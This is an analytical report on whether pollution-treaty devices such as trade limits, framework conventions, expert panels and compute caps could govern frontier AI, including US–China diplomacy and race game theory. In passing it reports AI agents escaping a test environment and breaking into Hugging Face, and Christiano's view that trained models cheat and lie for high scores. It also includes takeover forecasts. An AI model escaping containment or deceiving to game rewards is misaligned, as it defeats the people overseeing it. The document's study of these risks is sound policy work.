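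Pooling also hides how large each effect was. The studies measured such different things, from emissions to torture, that Hoffman and colleagues converted every result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If one study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another finds a cut of 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15 points, the first has a z-statistic of 4 and the second 1.3, although the second treaty's cut may have been ten times as large. A study as imprecise as Almer and Winkler's will usually have a low z-statistic whatever the treaty did. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have failed or may lack rigorous studies.

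Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing put social pressure on governments, which would fit the sulphur talks. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already about to act.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do better, perhaps because the need for consensus among many countries weakens a text. But smaller groups may also take on easier problems, and they can't always speak for the rest. Five countries drafted the Copenhagen accord, but the full conference did not adopt it.

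### Splitting climate into separate treaties

Barrett proposed in 2008 that governments stop trying to control every greenhouse gas and industry in one treaty. Economists like a single treaty because it lets countries make the cheapest cuts first, whether in methane, steel or forests. Barrett's objection is that one treaty has to be enforced as a whole, so its hardest part to enforce limits what it can require of the others. He would give each part its own agreement, with whatever tool suits it:

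| Part of the problem | Barrett's approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HFCs and two other groups of industrial gases | A treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol | It could cut these gases further than Kyoto did |
| Aluminium, steel, cement | Common standards, payments to poorer countries, trade restrictions | Production can easily move abroad |
| Electricity | Domestic laws that countries compare, joint research | Countries rarely trade it |
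| Ships and cars | Shared technical standards | Each country's switch makes the next one cheaper |
| Deforestation | Its own agreement | Forest cuts are hard to measure and can reverse |

Ships and cars have what economists call network effects, meaning they become more useful as more people adopt the same technology. A ship that runs on a new fuel is of little use if few ports sell that fuel. In the ten-country example, a cut costs a country 5.5 and brings that country a benefit of 1. If the cost falls by 0.6 for each other country that has already switched to the new fuel, it is still 1.3 after seven have switched, which is more than the benefit. After eight have switched, it is 0.7, so the last two countries gain by switching too. Barrett suggested that IMO members adopt a standard for hydrogen-powered container ships and ban large ships that did not meet it.

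The control of HFCs is the best evidence for Barrett's proposal, although HFCs were easy to control and governments already had a working treaty to add them to. In 2008 he thought the ozone treaty could not regulate them directly because they do not harm ozone, but governments added them to it in 2016.

Shipping should also have suited the proposal, because it is a single industry with its own UN agency and an established system of port inspections. One possible explanation for the failure to adopt the Net-Zero Framework is that governments chose the wrong kind of rule, which would support Barrett's argument. He points out that governments tried to limit oil discharges for decades, starting with a conference in 1926, before turning to equipment standards in the 1970s. The framework's limits on emissions per unit of energy are more like those discharge limits than a standard for engines or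 tanks.

The other explanation is that countries that oppose a broad treaty also oppose separate treaties on parts of the problem. Oil exporters object to a fuel standard for ships for the same reason that they object to a climate treaty. Negotiators also have less to offer them in a separate treaty, whereas under Kyoto they could give Russia spare allowances to sell. A large country can still link a separate treaty to other subjects, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs and visa restrictions. Talks on a plastics treaty, a narrower subject than climate, collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without any progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

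Barrett's plan also leaves electricity, one of the largest sources of carbon dioxide, without international enforcement. Countries would pass their own laws and compare their efforts, much as they do under the Paris Agreement. He accepts that separate treaties would fall short of the ideal, but argues that they would be better than what governments had tried.

Najam also favours dealing with climate change in small pieces, though he told GESDA that few of his colleagues agree. Haas replied that nobody can know in advance how the pieces will affect one another, so governments need a legal framework that can adapt. The history of HFCs supports both views. Governments could control HFCs separately from other greenhouse gases, but HFCs became a problem only because an earlier treaty had dealt with CFCs in isolation.

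## How the AI problem compares with pollution

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of these models, but a disaster caused by one of them could reach any country, much as pollution does. In some ways frontier AI resembles CFCs, which governments have brought under control, and in other ways it resembles carbon dioxide, which they have not. The main difference from both is that a country that keeps developing AI while others stop may gain power over them.

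### Harms that cross borders

Many AI harms stay within the country that allowed them. If biased software rejects job applicants or a faulty system disrupts a city's traffic, that country suffers the damage and has reason enough to act alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such local harms alongside others that could threaten everyone.

Misuse can cross borders because a pathogen or computer virus made with AI's help can spread anywhere. Loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend, can also cross borders. Accidents can do similar damage on a smaller scale. By September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according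 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). An arms race can do harm even if every system works as intended, because a government that fears falling behind may attack its rival.

Each tonne of carbon dioxide does a little damage, whereas the worst AI harms are single events that may never happen. Suppose ten countries each have a separate 5 per cent chance of causing an AI disaster that would hit them all. The combined risk is about 40 per cent. If nine of them stop, it falls to 5 per cent, so partial participation achieves most of the benefit, as it does with pollution. But if the danger comes from anyone building a sufficiently powerful system, one country that carries on may leave nearly all the risk in place.

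### Substitutes, producers and measurement

People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, so any gas that cooled as well could replace CFCs. Most AI users could likewise accept a substitute. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that several narrow systems, each better than people at one task, might bring the same economic benefits as one system that can do everything. But a government that wants military dominance has no substitute, because the power it wants is what makes the technology dangerous.

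Companies also cannot yet offer a safe version of the most capable systems. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures given in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a key training method behind ChatGPT. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

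Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did. Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. But unlike a tonne of CFCs, a trained model can be copied by anyone who has it. Some Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and spies may steal those that companies keep secret. A ban on trade with countries outside the agreement would therefore be harder to enforce than the one on CFCs.

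The gains from AI go mainly to the companies that build it, their customers and their home countries, while the worst dangers extend to everyone, including the builders. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks warnings of an AI takeover are overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If he is right, a treaty that let only a few approved companies build advanced models could increase that danger.

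Governments could count CFCs by the tonne. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, the computing power used to train or run models, which depends on specialised chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that an international body could track these chips from the factory onwards. Small amounts of compute would escape tracking, but probably not enough to train the most powerful models. Breaking rules on how people use a model might take only a few chips, so inspectors would find it easier to detect secret training than misuse.

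Even a full count of chips would not reveal what their owners were doing with them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, notes that critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons often point to how hard AI is to detect. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 in air samples taken thousands of kilometres from the factories, but a secret training run releases no such trace. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, so regulators would have to keep lowering any limit based on compute.

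The AI industry is powerful, but its leaders have called for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* describes the obstacles. Competition law might forbid the companies to slow down together, investors want profits, and Chinese rivals might catch up.

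Amodei was not proposing to stop training models, and some critics suspect that such warnings are advertising. His position is a little like DuPont's in 1986, when it backed limits that its rivals would also have to meet. But DuPont had support from part of the US government. President Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In that respect the AI companies are more like the shipowners who supported a carbon price without Washington's backing.

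### How much time there is

The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974. Governments took more than two years to sign it even after the discovery of the ozone hole made the problem urgent.

Some forecasts from late 2026 leave less time than that. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it takes over more of AI research. He thinks a group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, says Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

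These forecasts could easily be wrong, and LeCun would reject them. The comparison also depends on when the warnings began. If they began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how people might lose control of superintelligence, thirteen years will have passed by 2027. If the forecasts are roughly right, governments will have to act faster than they did on any of the pollution problems.

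A shock can speed up international cooperation for a while. Hatz recounts that in the years after the first atomic bombs, great powers seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The idea failed as the Cold War set in.

### What a country gains by carrying on

In the ten-country example, a country that leaves the treaty of ten raises its gain from 4.5 to 9, so the penalty for leaving must exceed 4.5 to keep it in. A country that resumes emitting carbon dioxide saves money but gains no power over the others, whereas one that resumes building frontier AI might. Let A be the value of that power to the country, and let H be the extra danger its AI creates for itself, beyond the loss of 1 already in the example. Leaving is then worth 9 + A − H, so the penalty must exceed 4.5 + A − H.

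| | A | H | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pollution | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Race with little danger to the racer | 20 | 1 | 23.5 |
| No race, but one country's AI endangers all | 0 | 9 | None |
| Race in which one country's AI endangers all | 20 | 9 | 15.5 |
| Race that would probably ruin the racer too | 20 | 30 | None |

When H is 9, one country's AI is enough to cause the whole danger. A country that leaves the treaty then destroys the benefit of the other nine's restraint, which was worth 9 to it. It can no longer free-ride, so without a race advantage it has no reason to leave. With an advantage of 20, however, only a penalty above 15.5 would keep it in. In the version of the example with trade penalties, the nine remaining members could impose only 5.4 in total.

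The penalty must also come before a country wins decisive power over the others, because after that it could ignore their tariffs. The other members therefore have to detect a breach early.

But the race advantage also makes the threat of retaliation more believable. When a country leaves the pollution treaty of ten, the other nine would lose by resuming their pollution, so they keep cutting. If a country leaves an AI treaty, the others have a strong reason to resume the work it restricted, because they would otherwise fall behind. A country that expects this cannot count on the others' continued restraint or on the full advantage, only on whatever head start it can build before they notice.

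### The "Manhattan Trap"

People who want the United States to race think that A is enormous and that the United States cannot let China build superintelligence first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage". That year a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

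Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that these assumptions make racing disastrous. In terms of the example, the assumptions that make A very large make H even larger.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Security does not solve this, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

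The racing state might also lose control of what it built. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so an advantage over every army and every rival AI would require a sudden leap, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would also have decisive power over their own country, which could end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

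Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoners' dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. Read in the way that matches their description, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. At one in nine, holding back and racing are each worth about 1.1 on average. This is why Katzke and Futerman think checks on compliance could be far from perfect. However, the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did, as in a prisoners' dilemma. If being left behind were worth −50 instead of 0, a state would have to be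 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

Their paper also includes a case in which a rational state races. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build, which requires fairly good verification.

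The higher the risk of losing control, the less certain a state needs to be. The table applies this reasoning to several published estimates of the danger:

| | Estimated risk | How sure a state must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (median) | About 10%, human extinction | 90% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, human extinction | 80–90% |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | 75% |
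| Paul Christiano | About 50%, AI takeover if companies build as fast and easily as they can | 50% |

The estimates cover different outcomes, so the last column is only a rough guide. The survey figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic.

#### Testing both sides' premises

The case for racing depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, which nobody has yet demonstrated. If AI improves gradually and spreads through many economies, other states can keep up and A is modest. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. The case also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Even Amodei, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority",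 now thinks that companies are moving too fast, though he still warns that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers.

Some evidence does support keeping an American lead. Hatz cites a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, presumably because neither can risk pausing. A large lead could then be safer than a small one, at least if the United States used it to slow down.

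Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on states understanding the dangers. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated will set H close to zero and race. The two also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and not yet part of the economy, so inspectors could check it without exposing other secrets. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies with the most advanced models also sell AI to businesses. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable.

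They hope that fear of war would be enough to enforce an agreement. Hatz describes a related proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power's ability to sabotage the other's AI infrastructure deters both from seeking dominance. The threat of sabotage would do less damage than a war if it worked, but it could start one if a government misjudged what its rival was building.

### Would either country gain by holding back alone?

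Sunstein asks of any treaty whether a country would gain by acting alone, as the United States expected to on CFCs. A country that holds back on AI is still exposed to other countries' mistakes. Suppose that the American and Chinese programmes each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of a disaster that would strike both countries, which makes the combined risk 19 per cent. If one country stops, the risk falls to 10 per cent, but that country may end up under the other's power.

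The United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead in AI. Trump said in September that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If he is right, a four-month slowdown would still leave it at least eight months ahead. Some precautions would also help the country more than they would set it back, because accidents and misuse of American models are likely to hurt Americans too. AI companies already voluntarily let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

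China has less to gain by holding back alone, since it would fall further behind the more advanced American programme. A joint freeze would raise another problem, because it would make the American lead permanent. According to one account in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In July 2026, Chinese commentators similarly claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026).

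A long halt would probably not benefit either government if it acted alone, but a joint halt could benefit both if the danger is anywhere near the estimates in the table. Sunstein's theory applies most clearly to countries that gain by acting alone and countries that lose whether they act alone or together, as the United States expected to under Kyoto. Frontier AI seems to fall between these two cases, so the outcome depends on whether each government trusts the other.

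### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and calls the technology "almost completely good", though he adds that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. In September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

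Xi Jinping puts more emphasis on safety. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The essay does not call for slowing down and may not signal a change in policy, as the blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). In September both leaders resisted calls for a slowdown, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

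The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. They agreed on an AI dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026, and in September they set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

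The US-China commitments on AI are so far mostly statements of intent. The leaders did not include their understanding on military AI in any written statement, and neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The talks resemble the early stage of the ozone negotiations, when the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to share research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

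Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

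## Treaty devices borrowed for AI

None of the understandings between Trump and Xi limits what either country may build. Researchers have drafted agreements that would set such limits, using devices also found in the pollution treaties. By December 2026, some of these devices existed for AI in some form. The EU sets conditions for selling AI in its market, the Council of Europe has adopted a framework convention, and two international groups of scientists have reviewed the evidence. But no country has accepted an international limit on the compute used to train a model, and payments for joining and rules for leaving cannot apply until some do.

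### Trade limits on uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would license its AI developers, and the organisation would check that the country's rules met a common minimum and that the regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), a few large countries could start the scheme, and the trade limits could draw in the rest.

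Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that fails. Certifying countries would also help governments protect their AI companies' secrets, because foreign inspectors would not need to look inside the companies.

A country might have to write the trade limits into its own law to receive a certificate. Enforcing a treaty usually requires governments to agree to punish someone, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided even naming China over CFC-11. With the limits already in law, they would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would first have to change its law.

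Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade. In the ten-country example with trade penalties, suppose that one country with a large market can impose a penalty of 2 on each outsider, and the other nine can impose 0.425 each. A small country that left the full treaty would gain 4.5 and lose 5.4, so it stays. The large country would lose only 3.8, because it doesn't face its own penalty, so it leaves. The next small country then faces penalties of only 3.4 and leaves too, and membership falls until six countries remain.

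Customs officers can stop chips at a border because chips are physical goods made in a few factories. Goods made with AI are much harder to control. An inspector cannot tell from a finished car whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country, and the ozone treaty's parties gave up on restricting trade in circuit boards made with CFCs for the same reason. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but it does so to protect its lead. China cannot end those restrictions by adopting safety rules, so they give it no reason to adopt any.

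The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the existing rule closest to these treaty devices. Companies anywhere must follow it to sell AI in the EU, and those with the largest models have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. But foreign governments cannot join the Act, and a company can keep developing a model without following the Act if it keeps that model out of the EU.

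Military AI is the biggest gap in both schemes. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Act excludes systems that companies sell solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, and other countries' AI laws often have similar exclusions. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. They argue that serious risks should appear first in private companies, which do most frontier work, and that arms control will take longer. Trade limits on civilian AI could make companies more careful, but a government that wanted power over its rivals could still develop AI in its own laboratories.

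### A framework convention

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention on AI with nine possible protocols. Some would share AI's benefits, some would address its global risks, and others would settle how countries make decisions about it. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

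José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas also favour a framework convention with protocols, because they fear that separate treaties on each AI issue would leave a patchwork of rules. Barrett drew the opposite lesson from climate change. Villalobos and Maas warn, however, that a framework can be too broad. To prevent this, they would list the protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating each, and decide at the start how members would check compliance. The climate convention had no such list, and its parties took five years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol, whereas the ozone convention had a protocol within two.

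The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first legally binding AI treaty in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it, and countries outside Europe may join, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties must prevent anyone from using AI systems to undermine democratic institutions. The signatories include the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

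The convention is a poor starting point for limits on frontier AI. It covers the use of AI by governments and by companies acting on their behalf, but lets each government choose how to handle the risks from other companies. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems. Ratification has also been slow. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101 for the EU to join, but the member states' governments still had to give final approval, according to sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The United States signed under President Biden, but Trump is unlikely to seek ratification.

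Starting with a framework that sets no limits may also take too long. Because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer thinned, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes reversing the order of the ozone talks, so that countries accept limits first and work out afterwards when to lift them.

### Sharing the benefits

The best-known proposal for rewarding countries that join is the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together keep essential inputs such as chips from countries that stayed out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and deny it to everyone else. Controlling access to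 chips would then both reward countries for joining and penalize them for staying out, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed a fund and a trade ban to do this.

Most governments have a reason to want such an offer. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Trager and colleagues would also have the international organisation monitor domestic AI companies on behalf of countries that cannot afford their own regulator.

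Payments would help most with countries that could host data centres for companies escaping the limits. They would do little about the United States and China, which already have the chips and would be the donors. The Multilateral Fund could pay a refrigerator factory the extra cost of a new coolant, but it is unclear whether any sum would compensate a government for giving up a military advantage.

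The payment could also spread the danger the treaty is meant to contain. Money for a new coolant did not help anyone make CFCs, but chips and expertise would help a country build advanced AI. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn nuclear secrets. If donors respond by sharing only weak systems, the offer becomes less attractive. Hatz reports the related objection that a club of advanced states would entrench global inequality, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear treaties. No treaty fund of this kind exists.

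### Expert panels without a treaty

Governments have copied scientific assessment more readily than any other treaty device. Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. The UN then created a panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs. The experts serve three-year terms independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

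The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's web page lists seven subjects, from trends in AI science to economic effects and child safety. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva a few days later, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the next report is due before a second dialogue in May 2027. The panel also found that there are more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide and that hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

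The ozone panels had a narrower job. Governments asked them whether the existing limits were tight enough and whether particular substitutes worked, and could quickly turn the answers into binding limits. The UN's AI panel has a scientific role, not a regulatory one, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes, so its findings alone would not change anyone's obligations.

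The UN AI panel's independence has a drawback too. The ozone treaty's technology panel drew many of its members from industry, but the UN's AI experts do not work for the few companies that hold the most advanced models and the detailed results of testing them. The AI panel also included only findings with broad scientific consensus, which protects its credibility but makes it slow. The panel acknowledges that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act.

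There are also questions that no panel can answer yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, as saying that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A panel could more usefully estimate how much compute a given ability now requires, because a treaty limiting compute would need that figure updated every year.

### Counting compute and tracking chips

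Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, and a chip can perform only so many per second. Inspectors who know how many chips a developer has, and how long it has had them, can therefore work out the largest model it could have trained. Most treaty proposals limit the number of operations. The lowest limit that Scholefield and colleagues found was 10²¹ (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The campaign group PauseAI proposed 10²⁵. The table shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at full speed, would take to reach various limits.

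| Operations | Where the figure appears | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 18 hours |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: inspectors must approve anything larger | 1 week |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues: licence needed above this; Scher and colleagues: ban above this | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: extra duties; PauseAI's proposal | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order on reporting, since revoked | 200 years |

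Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed draft treaty. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission.

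Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into data centres that it had declared to an international technical body. The country would list the chips in a register, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Training a model up to the limit on an unregistered cluster of the permitted size would take two years. Small clusters working together over a network would count as one cluster.

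The United States and China would form the executive council, and either could veto any decision. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which probably could not sign. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

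#### Is a chip like a ballast tank?

The rule on tanker equipment worked partly because a segregated ballast tank holds only sea water, but the same cluster of chips can run an existing model, which the draft allows, or train a new one that breaks the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as where they were, and at first this would require regular physical access.

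Aarne and Petrie propose building the rule into the chip, as the tanker rules built theirs into the ship. Each AI chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. An international body would oversee the factories and examine a random sample of the output. If it examined one chip in a thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. Rival countries would first have to trust the design, and might insist on developing it together. Chips already in use would lack the processor, so governments would have to register and watch them separately.

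#### Better methods need fewer chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so a developer could train it without telling anyone. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

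The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea needs no equipment that an inspector could look for. The small number of skilled people will also help less if AI systems do more of the research, as Christiano expects. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

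They acknowledge that the United States would also give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that a government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. But they think racing to superintelligence carries more risk of tyranny, since a handful of people would control the result. They wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign, and suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The new US–China channel for warning of AI incidents is a step of that kind. Governments have not set up an international register of chips.

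### Changing the limit and leaving the treaty

A limit on compute would have to fall every year to keep up with better training methods, and rise once development was safe.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The Montreal Protocol's parties can outvote a member and bind it to a tighter limit, but a government is unlikely to accept that rule for its most valuable technology. The veto might be necessary to get both countries to join, but it lets either of them keep a limit that has become too loose.

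Loosening a limit has less precedent. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover how a single country can leave. Scher and colleagues would loosen limits on AI only after years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and after experts agree that the methods work, which could take decades.

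Finke compares several tests for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

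He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This favours any member that wants to resume racing, since it could end the agreement by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that approval by some of the members could be enough, which would remove that advantage but might deter the same country from joining.

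A country could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke bases the period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. In his scenario, a country that was far behind buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a leading data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training. In a study he cites, about seven in ten of 86 international agreements have a longer notice period.

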